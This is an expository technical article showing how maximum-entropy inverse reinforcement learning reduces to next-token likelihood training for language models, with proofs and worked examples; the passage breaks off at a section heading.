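# Why maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning reduces to likelihood training for language models

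## Inverse reinforcement learning and text generation as a sequence of choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function, which scores each action with a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function is often hard to write down. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. But people can demonstrate tasks such as walking or driving with little effort, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain such demonstrations.

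Most early applications of inverse reinforcement learning concerned robots and drivers, but language models also learn from demonstrations. A language model writes text by repeatedly picking a next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its demonstrations are texts that people have written. The usual training method raises the probability that the model assigns to each token the human writer chose, without using a reward. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the most popular form, looks very different. To compare the two, we first have to describe writing as a decision problem.

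### States, actions and rewards

The standard description of a decision problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a *state* s, which contains everything about the situation that bears on what can happen next. The agent takes an *action* a. A *transition rule* T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and a *reward function* r(s, a) gives the score for that step. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The states and actions from start to finish form a *trajectory* τ, and its probability is a product of factors from the world and factors from the agent:

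p(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ)

The total reward along a trajectory is its return. Many applications give distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy.

Text generation fits this description closely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the language model as an agent that chooses one token based on all the text so far, appends it, and repeats. The state is therefore the *prefix*, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000 to 128,000. The policy is the probability distribution over next tokens that the model's output layer already produces for each prefix.

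In the notation of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), a prompt x is the initial state, and the state after the tokens y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ is the pair of the prompt and those tokens. Choosing yₜ appends it to the sequence. This transition rule, called the *token dynamics* here, is deterministic and known in advance, whereas a robot's designers may have to estimate how a motor responds to a command.

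Texts also have to end, so the vocabulary contains an end token. In *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026), choosing this token moves the process to an absorbing state, which it never leaves. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also sets a maximum length, which keeps the number of possible texts finite. These formulations all use no discount (γ = 1), so the return of a text is the sum of its token rewards.

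Prefixes form a tree, with the prompt at the root and one branch for each token. In chess, different orders of moves can lead to the same position. In the *token tree* exactly one sequence of tokens leads from the prompt to any given prefix, because the prefix is a record of that sequence. (Two different token sequences may spell the same string of letters. They still count as different prefixes.)

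Engineers who train language models by ordinary reinforcement learning commonly score only the finished response. In *Baselines and Score Centering*, for example, every token before the end token gets zero reward, and the end token gets the score of the whole text. Inverse reinforcement learning starts without a given score, and a candidate reward may assign a number to any token after any prefix.

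### The inverse problem and its many solutions

In 1998, Stuart Russell stated the problem of inverse reinforcement learning as determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its physical environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces this formulation. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell began *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterizing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

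That set is never small. It always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect in a task of fixed length, but not in text, where the writer decides when to stop. A positive constant per token favours long texts, and a negative one favours short texts. Beyond constant rewards, Gleave and Toyer distinguish changes to the reward that never alter the optimal policy, such as a change of scale, from changes that do alter it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. The demonstrations cannot resolve either kind of ambiguity. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, so there may be no informative reward under which their behaviour is exactly optimal.

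Learning a reward from an expert's behaviour may generalize better than copying the behaviour directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. Direct copying, which roboticists call behaviour cloning, may teach the robot to turn right at a certain intersection but not what to do at intersections the expert never reached. If the robot instead learns a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, it can apply that preference on those streets too. A learned reward can also help a robot whose body differs from the expert's, since the expert's own actions might be poor ones for that robot. This hope of generalization makes the comparison with language models interesting.

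### The maximum-entropy principle

Early methods narrowed the choice of reward by looking for one under which the demonstrator beats every alternative by a wide margin. They struggle when the demonstrations are imperfect and no single reward makes them clearly best. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) took a probabilistic approach instead.

Their method starts from *features*, which are measurable properties of a trajectory. For taxi routes in Pittsburgh, they used 22 counts, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. They assumed that a trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum R(τ) = θ·f(τ), where f(τ) is the list of its feature counts and the weights θ are unknown. Pieter Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that if an imitator's expected counts equal the demonstrator's, the two earn the same expected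 reward under every choice of θ, so the imitator doesn't need to know the true weights.

However, many distributions over trajectories have the same expected counts. The maximum-entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957, selects the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), among those consistent with the known facts. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A less even distribution would favor some trajectories in ways the matched features do not support. A second justification comes from game theory. If an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those consistent with the facts, the maximum-entropy prediction minimizes the worst-case expected log loss (the negative log-probability of what actually happens).

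The features determine how much the maximum-entropy principle leaves random. Suppose the only features are a text's length and its number of question marks. The maximum-entropy distribution then matches the averages of both in human writing but is random in every other respect, so nearly all its texts are gibberish. A fitting procedure's *reward class* is the set of reward functions it can choose from. In this example, the class contains only weighted sums of the two counts, and a larger class would let the fitted distribution come closer to human text.

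### The trajectory-level and causal-entropy models

Finding the distribution of highest entropy is a constrained optimization problem, and the standard tool is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. With a multiplier θᵢ for each feature and a further one, λ, to make the probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives −log p(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0. Solving for p(τ) yields the *trajectory-level model*:

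p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over all feasible trajectories τ′

The multipliers are the reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. To fit the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximize the log-probability of the demonstrations. The gradient is the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected counts under the model, so it is zero exactly when the two match.

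Their data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. On 53 percent of held-out trips, the model's most likely route matched the driver's over at least 90 percent of the distance, compared with 51 percent for the best competing model, a modest but statistically significant difference. They treated the road network as deterministic, so choosing a road puts the driver on that road, much as choosing a token appends that token.

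For worlds with random transitions, they multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities, which required assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this part of the original derivation as heuristic and the deterministic part as rigorous. They also properly derive the random case from a different principle, which is to stay as close as possible to the world's own dynamics while matching the features.

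Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) changed the model itself in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. In a random world, an agent learns the next state only after acting, so future states cannot influence its present choice. Entropy taken over whole trajectories ignores this order and also counts the world's randomness as part of the agent's behaviour. According to Osa and colleagues, this can produce policies that head for the more random regions of the state space. The 2010 version counts only the randomness of each choice, given what the agent knows at the time. In a Markov decision process, this *causal entropy* is the expected value of −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ). The *causal-entropy model* is the policy that maximizes causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's expected features.

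The solution takes the form of a recursion that runs backwards from the end. Without a discount it reads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The *soft action value* Q is the reward of an action plus the expected value of the state that follows. The *soft value* V of a state is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its Q values, and is zero in the absorbing state. Replacing this softened maximum with the largest Q value would give the classical equations for an optimal policy. V exceeds the largest Q value by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The resulting policy is *soft-optimal*, meaning that it maximizes expected reward plus entropy, with equal weight on the two. The weight on entropy is called the temperature, so this policy is optimal at temperature 1.

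For example, suppose that a prompt allows three replies, "No", "Yes, today" and "Yes, always", that "Yes," is a single token, and that every reward is zero. After "Yes," there are two possible continuations, each with Q = 0, so V = log 2. After "No" only the end token remains, so V = 0. At the prompt, Q is therefore 0 for "No" and log 2 for "Yes,", which gives V = log(1 + 2) = log 3. The policy picks "No" with probability 1/3 and "Yes," with probability 2/3, so each complete reply has probability 1/3. A rule that scored each token only by the best reward still reachable after it would give "No" probability 1/2. If the reward for "No" were 1, its soft-optimal probability would rise from 1/3 to e/(e + 2), or about 0.58.

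Under the ordinary definition of optimality, a zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. Adding the entropy term leaves only one optimal policy, so demonstrations can provide evidence against a zero reward.

Gleave and Toyer show that fitting the causal-entropy model also amounts to maximum likelihood. The weights that match the features are those that make the demonstrations most probable under the soft-optimal policy. With likelihood as the objective, a neural network can compute the reward in place of a weighted sum of fixed features, but the original justification by feature matching then no longer applies. The algorithm they describe repeatedly solves the soft value equations for the current reward, compares the resulting policy with the demonstrations, and adjusts the reward. If it were applied literally to text, solving the equations would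 require covering every continuation of the prompt, and with 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵ continuations of length ten.

### Likelihood training

Language-model developers ordinarily do something much simpler. *Likelihood training*, also known as teacher forcing or supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the model's parameters to minimize

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token of every demonstrated text. At each position the model receives the human writer's prefix, even where its own earlier choices would have been different, and the loss depends on the probability it gives to the human writer's next token. If a reply consists of three tokens, counting the end token, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. That is also −log 0.36, and 0.36 is the probability of the whole reply. In the terms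 of Gammelli and colleagues this is behaviour cloning, with prefixes as states and tokens as actions.

This loss contains no reward or soft value, and computing it requires no sum over possible continuations. Inverse reinforcement learning seems to need all three. The question is whether the two procedures are still the same when the demonstrations are text, and which assumptions make them so. If they are the same, two more questions follow. The first is whether a model trained on human writing has thereby learned a reward, or whether the result is trivial because any model is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities. The second is whether inverse reinforcement learning could learn something more from the same texts under other assumptions.

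## Why the trajectory-level and causal-entropy models coincide for text

The trajectory-level model of 2008 scores a complete text, while the causal-entropy model of 2010 assigns a probability to each choice in turn. For text, any given reply has the same probability under both models. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019) note in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two models are identical whenever every transition has probability 0 or 1. This can be proved by comparing the quantities that the models maximize, or by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices.

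### Proof by entropy

Both models maximize entropy while matching the same features, but the trajectory-level model uses the entropy of the whole trajectory, states and actions together. The chain rule for entropy splits this quantity step by step, and without a discount Gleave and Toyer obtain

H(trajectory) = Σₜ H(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) + Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ)

The left-hand sum is the transition entropy, which measures how uncertain each new state is given the previous state and action. The right-hand sum is the causal entropy.

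In text, the old prefix and the chosen token fully determine the new prefix, so transitions add no entropy. The starting state adds none either, because the prompt is given. Trajectory entropy therefore equals causal entropy for every policy.

The trajectory-level and causal-entropy models have the same objective, but the first chooses any distribution over complete texts and the second chooses a policy. For text, these choices are equivalent. Given a distribution over complete texts, the policy's probability for a token after a prefix is the total probability of texts that begin with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to show that distributions over texts and policies correspond one to one.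 Since entropy is strictly concave and the feature constraints are linear in the probabilities, there is only one maximum, so both models have the same solution.

A language model normally samples its tokens at random, so one prompt can lead to many texts. This randomness does not affect the proof because it comes from the policy and so counts as causal entropy. Transition entropy measures only the randomness in what happens after the model picks a token, and it is zero because the token is always added to the prefix.

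When transitions are random, the transition entropy is greater than zero, and Osa and colleagues call it a "bonus entropy". Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with one outcome and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and every reward is zero. The entropy over the three possible trajectories is highest when each has probability 1/3, which means the agent gambles two-thirds of the time. Causal entropy is highest when the agent gambles half the time. The extra gambling in the first case comes entirely from the uncertainty of the gamble's outcome.

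### Proof by telescoping

The other proof starts from the soft-optimal policy and works out the probability of a whole text. Let s₁ be the prompt x, let y₁, …, yₙ be the tokens of the reply including the end token, and let sₙ₊₁ be the absorbing state. Multiplying the probabilities of the choices gives

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ exp(Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ))

In general, Q contains an expectation over possible next states. Here there is only one, so Q(sₜ, yₜ) = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁). After this substitution the product becomes

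p(y | x) = exp( Σₜ [ r(sₜ, yₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ] )

Each prefix between the prompt and the end now contributes its soft value twice, with a plus sign when the writer arrives there and a minus sign when the writer moves on. These terms cancel. The absorbing state has value zero, so only the value of the prompt is left:

p(y | x) = exp(R(y)) / exp V(x)

This is the trajectory-level formula. Because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, exp V(x) must equal Z, the sum of exp(R) over those replies. Blondel and colleagues prove the same pair of equalities for language models.

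The derivation follows a lemma by Gleave and Toyer, which requires deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, here the prompt. Without a fixed starting state, a single trajectory-level model covering all prompts would favor those with more rewarding replies, as if the writer had chosen them. If users send two prompts equally often, and Z is 8 for one and 2 for the other, the model would give the first a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Giving each prompt its own Z removes the problem.

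The cancellation also requires a discount factor γ of 1. When γ is below 1, a prefix contributes +γV on arrival and −V on departure, which leaves a remainder at every step. Gleave and Toyer keep a similar formula by raising the probability of the action at step t to the power γᵗ, but the result is no longer a proper probability distribution.

Both proofs rely on deterministic transitions, not on the token tree, so the two models also agree on road networks where routes split and rejoin. The tree matters for the choice of reward. Blondel and colleagues observe that any score for a complete text can be written as a sum of token rewards, since the whole score can be assigned to the last token. This works because the prefix before that token contains all the earlier text. In a road network, a junction can be reached by different routes, so a score that depends on the entire route generally can't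 be assigned to the last step.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose a reply has exactly two tokens, each A or B, and exp(R) is 4 for AA, 2 for AB, 1 for BA and 1 for BB. (The end token follows automatically and can be ignored.) The trajectory-level model adds these weights to get Z = 8, then divides each by 8.

For the causal-entropy model, we put the whole reward on the second token and work backwards. The soft value is log(4 + 2) = log 6 after A and log(1 + 1) = log 2 after B. At the prompt it is log(6 + 2) = log 8, so exp V(prompt) is again 8. The policy therefore chooses A first with probability 6/8 = 3/4. After A, it chooses A again with probability 4/6 = 2/3, and after B, it chooses A with probability 1/2.

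| Reply | exp(R) | Trajectory-level model | Causal-entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4 | 4/8 = 1/2 | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |
| AB | 2 | 2/8 = 1/4 | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| BA | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| BB | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |

In terms of the original weights, the probability of AA is 6/8 × 4/6. The sixes cancel, as the soft values did in the proof, leaving 4/8.

The entropies agree as well. The entropy of the four replies is 1.75 bits. The first choice has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The second has an entropy of 0.92 bits after A, which happens three-quarters of the time, and 1 bit after B, which happens one-quarter of the time. The total is 0.81 + (0.75 × 0.92) + (0.25 × 1) = 1.75 bits.

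The soft values are essential here because they make the soft-optimal policy prefer A at the first step, where A leads to better replies. A rule that turned the immediate rewards at each step directly into probabilities would choose A and B equally often at the start, since the first token earns nothing by itself. AA would then get probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Moving some of the reward to the first token would not change any probability in the table. If the first A had a reward of log 2, and the token after it had a reward of log 2 for A and 0 for B, the total rewards for AA and AB would be the same as before. The soft value after the first A would fall from log 6 to log 3, but the log 2 reward for that A would offset the drop.

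### Equal rewards and similar texts

Under both models, the ratio of two texts' probabilities depends only on the difference between their total rewards, not on which other texts are available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Mai and colleagues consider it a weakness. In their example, three routes have equal rewards, but two of them share a road until they split just before the destination. As the separate stretches shrink to nothing, a traveller would hardly distinguish these two routes. One would expect probabilities of 1/2 for the third route and 1/4 for each of the similar ones, but the standard model gives each route 1/3.

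Wording had the same effect in the earlier example, where the two replies beginning with "Yes," together got twice the probability of "No". A reward function can correct this by scoring each of several similar phrasings lower, if the reward class allows it.

Mai and colleagues generalize the entropy so that the log-probability of a choice is (Q − V)/μ(s), where the temperature μ(s) can differ between states. Their model recovered rewards and demonstrated trajectories better than the standard models on taxi data and in a grid world. But when μ varies, the soft values no longer cancel along a trajectory, so the trajectory's probability no longer depends on total reward alone. The equality between the two standard models therefore also relies on using one temperature at every prefix.

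### What goes wrong when outcomes are random

Only one step of the telescoping proof requires deterministic transitions: replacing the expected value of the next state with the value of the only possible next state. For random environments, the 2008 model multiplied exp(R) by the transition probabilities, and Gammelli and colleagues still teach a version that includes the environment's randomness in their 2026 textbook. A small gamble shows how this approach fails.

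An agent can choose "safe", which always returns log 2, or "risky", which returns log 8 or 0 with equal probability. The exponentials of these returns are 2, 8 and 1.

| Trajectory | Chance of the outcome | exp(return) | Weight | Model probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4/13 |
| Risky, good outcome | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 8/13 |
| Risky, bad outcome | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/13 |

The trajectory-level model thus gives the risky action a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69. It also implies that the good outcome follows that action 8/9 of the time, although the true probability is 1/2. No agent could behave this way, because even one that always took the risky action would get the good outcome only half the time, and the model gives that outcome a probability of 8/13, or about 0.62. More generally, Gleave and Toyer state that if a transition has probability ε, no policy can give a trajectory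 containing it a probability above ε, however large the reward.

The causal-entropy model averages over the risky action's two outcomes before comparing the actions. Q is ½ log 8, or about 1.04, for the risky action and log 2, or about 0.69, for the safe one. The exponentials of these values are about 2.83 and 2, so the risky action has probability 2.83/4.83, or about 0.59. Each of its outcomes keeps its probability of 1/2.

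The difference between the models comes down to how each one values an uncertain future:

Trajectory-level: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Causal-entropy: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

For the gamble, the trajectory-level expression gives log 4.5 ≈ 1.50 and the causal-entropy expression gives 1.04. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is never smaller than the plain average, so the trajectory-level model always values a gamble at least as highly as the causal-entropy model does. When only one next state is possible, both expressions reduce to r(s, a) + V(s′).

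A softened maximum over actions makes sense because an agent can choose good actions more often. The trajectory-level model applies the same kind of operation to outcomes, as if the agent could also choose which outcome follows an action. *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations, states that the model implies a demonstrator can "control" the environment. Its RiskyPath task tests for this error.

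Snoswell and colleagues justify the random version by minimizing a divergence from the world's own dynamics. If we split this divergence into steps, as we did with entropy above, we get the negative of the causal entropy plus a penalty for the imaginary control, that is, for changing the transition probabilities. If we hold those probabilities at their true values, the penalty is zero and we are left with the causal-entropy model. Otherwise, the solution changes them whenever the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. In the gamble, raising the probability of the good outcome from 1/2 to 8/9 incurs a penalty of 0.34 and adds 0.81 to the expected return. The net gain, 0.46 when computed from unrounded values, equals the gap between 1.50 and 1.04.

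The error can be much larger than in this example. In Gleave and Toyer's version of RiskyPath, a long route always reaches the goal, worth 1, while a shortcut is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a state worth −100. They note that with a small enough discount factor, the trajectory-level model assigns the shortcut a higher probability than the long route, even though the shortcut's expected return is always lower. Without discounting or rewards along the way, the model still gives the shortcut a probability of about 1/3, because the −100 outcome has almost no weight. The causal-entropy model gives the shortcut a probability of roughly 10⁻²².

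Inferring rewards with the trajectory-level model produces the corresponding mistake in the other direction. If an observer knows that the risky action returns log 8 or 0 with equal odds, and sees an agent choose "safe" and "risky" equally often, the causal-entropy model implies that the safe action is worth 1.04. The trajectory-level model implies that it is worth 1.50, because it treats the agent as able to make the lucky outcome more likely. This mistake can't occur in ordinary text generation, where the chosen token fully determines the next state, but a reply from a user or a tool would reintroduce chance.

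### How the partition function becomes a sum over tokens

The normalizing sum Z is also called the *partition function*. Even for short texts, it has far too many terms to add up one by one, but a language model can still compute the exact probability of a given 100-token text.

The telescoping proof explains how the sum divides into steps. Every prefix has a partition function of its own, Z(s) = exp V(s), which adds up exp(remaining reward) over all the ways to finish from that prefix. The probability of a token is then

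π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) · Z(s followed by a) / Z(s)

In the two-token example, the prompt has Z = 8 and the prefix A has Z = 6. For each prefix, Z(s) is also the sum of exp Q(s, a) over the vocabulary. Given the Q values along a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, computing the text's probability therefore takes 100 sums of 32,000 terms each, or 3.2 million terms in total. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying off a debt in instalments rather than all at once.

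The per-step sums are small only because each Q value already includes the sum over everything that could follow. If we are given a reward function instead, we still have to compute that larger sum. On a road network, backward recursion does this efficiently because many routes pass through the same junction, whose value needs to be computed only once. The exact algorithm by Snoswell and colleagues takes time proportional to the length of the longest demonstration. In a token tree, routes never rejoin after they split, so the recursion has to visit every prefix separately, and the number of prefixes grows exponentially with length, as Blondel and colleagues point out.

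A language model avoids the recursion because it never starts from a reward. For each prefix, its network directly outputs one number, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. A token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe the sum over continuations as absorbed into these outputs. The logits serve as Q, and likelihood training fits them to demonstrations.

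*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) notes that normalizing the distribution over each next token is enough to normalize the distribution over whole texts. This requires every text to end eventually, which Blondel and colleagues guarantee by forcing the end token at the maximum length.

Since the two models assign the same probability to every text, generating one token at a time does not by itself make a model ignore what comes later. The correct logits for the first token already depend on every possible ending. Blondel and colleagues think this partly explains how next-token predictors can plan ahead. Miranda discusses Yann LeCun's related argument that errors compound in token-by-token generation. If every token independently carries a 1 percent chance of an irreparable mistake, only about 37 percent of 100-token texts avoid one. But a sequence-level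 model that assigns the same probabilities to whole texts produces the same proportion of bad ones, so the mistakes come from inaccurate probabilities and not from dividing the calculation into tokens.

Accurate logits can be much harder to represent than the reward behind them. For example, a short program can check whether a completed sudoku grid is correct. But if a model writes the grid cell by cell, and correct grids have reward 0 while incorrect ones are forbidden, the soft value of a partly filled grid is the logarithm of the number of correct ways to complete it, which is far harder to calculate. Dai and Du note that even when rewards involve only pairs of tokens, summing over the unwritten tokens generally produces a complicated function of the whole prefix, and a different function if the tokens come in another order. In their view, large language models cope with this because text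 has a natural order and a Transformer is flexible enough to use the entire prefix. The proofs show that the right logits exist, but a network of limited size may only approximate them.

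## How fitting the model becomes next-token likelihood training

The calculations so far took a reward as given and found the probability of each text under it. Fitting instead searches the reward class for the reward that makes the demonstrated texts most probable. For any reward class, the quantity to maximize is the one in the likelihood loss. If the class is unrestricted, we can search over logits instead of rewards, which is ordinary next-token training.

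### The log-probability of a demonstration

Let π_r be the soft-optimal policy for a reward r. Under the causal-entropy model, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum of three parts:

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ log π_r(aₜ | sₜ)

Only the last part depends on the reward. The environment determines the starting state and the transition rule, so their terms are constants in the fit, and maximizing the log-probability of the demonstrations means maximizing the sum of log π_r. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) treat this sum as the common objective of four methods from machine learning and economics, and they allow random transitions. In text, every transition term is log 1 = 0, and the sum of log π_r is exactly −L, the negative of the likelihood loss.

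The next-token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole text because each one conditions only on earlier tokens. Dai and Du contrast this with pseudolikelihood, which predicts each token from the tokens on both sides of it. The log-probabilities from those predictions do not add up to the log-probability of the text.

The two procedures now differ only in how they compute the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning derives Q from a reward, while in likelihood training the network's logits ℓ(s, a) take the place of Q directly. The loss becomes

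L = −Σₜ [ ℓ(sₜ, yₜ) − log Σₐ exp ℓ(sₜ, a) ]

This is the *cross-entropy* loss that language-model developers use. It still contains the soft value V(sₜ), which is the logarithm on the right. If a prefix allows three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, then V is 2.41. If the writer chose the first token, which has probability 0.67, the loss is 0.41.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives which Q minimize this loss when Q can be any function. The average loss is the sum of the entropy of the demonstrator's choices, which no model can reduce, and a divergence between the demonstrator's probabilities and the model's, which is zero only when the two agree. A Q therefore minimizes the loss exactly when its exponentials, once normalized, equal the demonstrator's choice probabilities at all the prefixes that the demonstrations cover.

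Replacing Q with logits still needs justification because inverse reinforcement learning searches over rewards. Searching freely over Q is equivalent only if every Q comes from some reward in the reward class.

### From rewards to Q and back

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove in *From r to Q* that rewards and soft action values correspond one to one in the token tree.

The backward recursion for soft values computes Q from a reward. Every text ends, and the soft value at the end is zero, so the recursion gives each Q exactly one value. Earlier proofs for general decision problems, including one in *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), rely on a discount factor below 1 to guarantee a unique solution in tasks that never end. The discount is unnecessary here because the tree of texts is finite.

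Getting from Q to a reward takes one subtraction, called *reward inversion*:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s followed by a)

The soft value of the longer prefix can be computed directly from the Q values at that prefix, so this direction needs no recursion. Q also doesn't need a separate argument for the time step. In tasks of limited length, the best action usually depends on how many steps remain, but *ShiQ* (2025) points out that the prefix already contains that information.

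For a small example, take replies of two tokens, each A or B, and suppose a network's logits have these exponentials:

| Prefix | exp Q for A | exp Q for B | exp V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Reward inversion gives a first A a reward of log 3 − log 3 = 0 and a first B a reward of 0 − log 2 = −log 2. A second A after an A has a reward of log 2, and all other second tokens have a reward of 0. The total rewards are therefore log 2 for AA, 0 for AB and −log 2 for both BA and BB. Their exponentials are 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 4, the value of exp V at the prompt. Dividing by 4 gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which equal the products of the network's token probabilities.

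Other rewards fit equally well. Adding 5 to both logits after the prefix A moves 5 units of reward from the first A to the token after it, without changing any probability. Adding 5 to both logits at the prompt raises the total reward of every reply by 5, again without changing any probability. The likelihood loss does not control these constants, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward behind a set of logits may not be smooth or well-behaved.

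Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one soft value per state. The example has six rewards, three independent probabilities and three free soft values. Given the soft values, the policy determines the reward completely.

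For this to work, the soft value after the end token must be zero. If each finished text could have its own terminal value, any total reward would be compatible with any policy, because the terminal value could make up the difference. Economists, who study the same model as dynamic discrete choice, usually remove the remaining ambiguity in the reward by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known. Kang gives the example of John Rust's 1987 study of bus maintenance, where the known quantity is the cost of replacing an engine, but text has no obvious equivalent.

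### What each assumption contributes

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to likelihood training by relying on deterministic token dynamics, which make the soft values telescope, and on the absence of a discount. The proof is valid, but most of what seems to require determinism follows from leaving the reward class unrestricted.

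Consider the causal-entropy model in a world with random transitions. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any Q that produces this policy. Then define the reward as

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[V(s′)]

where the expectation runs over the possible next states. Under this reward, Q satisfies the soft value equations, so the policy is soft-optimal. A class that contains every reward function contains this one. Searching over rewards is then the same as searching over all positive policies, and the objective is still the sum of log π. Nowhere does the argument assume that an action has only one possible outcome.

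Kang reaches the same conclusion by analysing IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, which fits Q directly and reads the reward off afterwards. Without its penalty on the reward, the IQ-Learn objective equals the expected log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, whether or not transitions are random. (With a penalty, as *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, the method becomes likelihood training plus an extra term.)

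Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a gamble, and gambles in seven decisions out of ten. The unrestricted causal-entropy fit gives the gamble a probability of 0.7, so the gamble's Q value is higher than the safe action's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. The fit doesn't use the gamble's outcome probabilities, which an observer needs only to infer the rewards from the Q values.

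#### Determinism

In the trajectory-level model, the transition terms are constants in the fit only when transitions are deterministic. When outcomes are random, the model shifts their probabilities towards states with higher soft values, so the transition terms depend on the reward.

Suppose the gamble has a good outcome with probability one half, but in the demonstrations it came out well 70% of the time. An unrestricted trajectory-level fit raises the soft value of the good outcome until the model gives it a probability of 0.7, which in effect attributes luck to preference. This particular error fades as the data grow, because the observed frequency approaches one half. The causal-entropy fit avoids the error with any amount of data, and neither model can make it with text, where the outcome of a token is certain.

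Determinism also makes the telescoping sum exact for each demonstration. Gleave and Toyer simplify the log-likelihood to the total reward minus the soft value of the starting state. When transitions are random, this simplification replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the state that actually followed. The replacement is correct on average if the demonstrations follow the true transition probabilities, but a finite sample may not match them exactly.

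In the previous comparison of the two models, the gamble returned log 8 or 0 with equal probability, and the alternative returned log 2. Under the causal-entropy model, the log-probability of gambling is −0.53. The simplified expression gives 0.50 after a good outcome and −1.57 after a bad one. These average to −0.53, but neither is the log-probability of the choice, and 0.50 would correspond to a probability above 1. For text, the simplified expression gives the correct log-probability for each individual reply.

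#### Known dynamics

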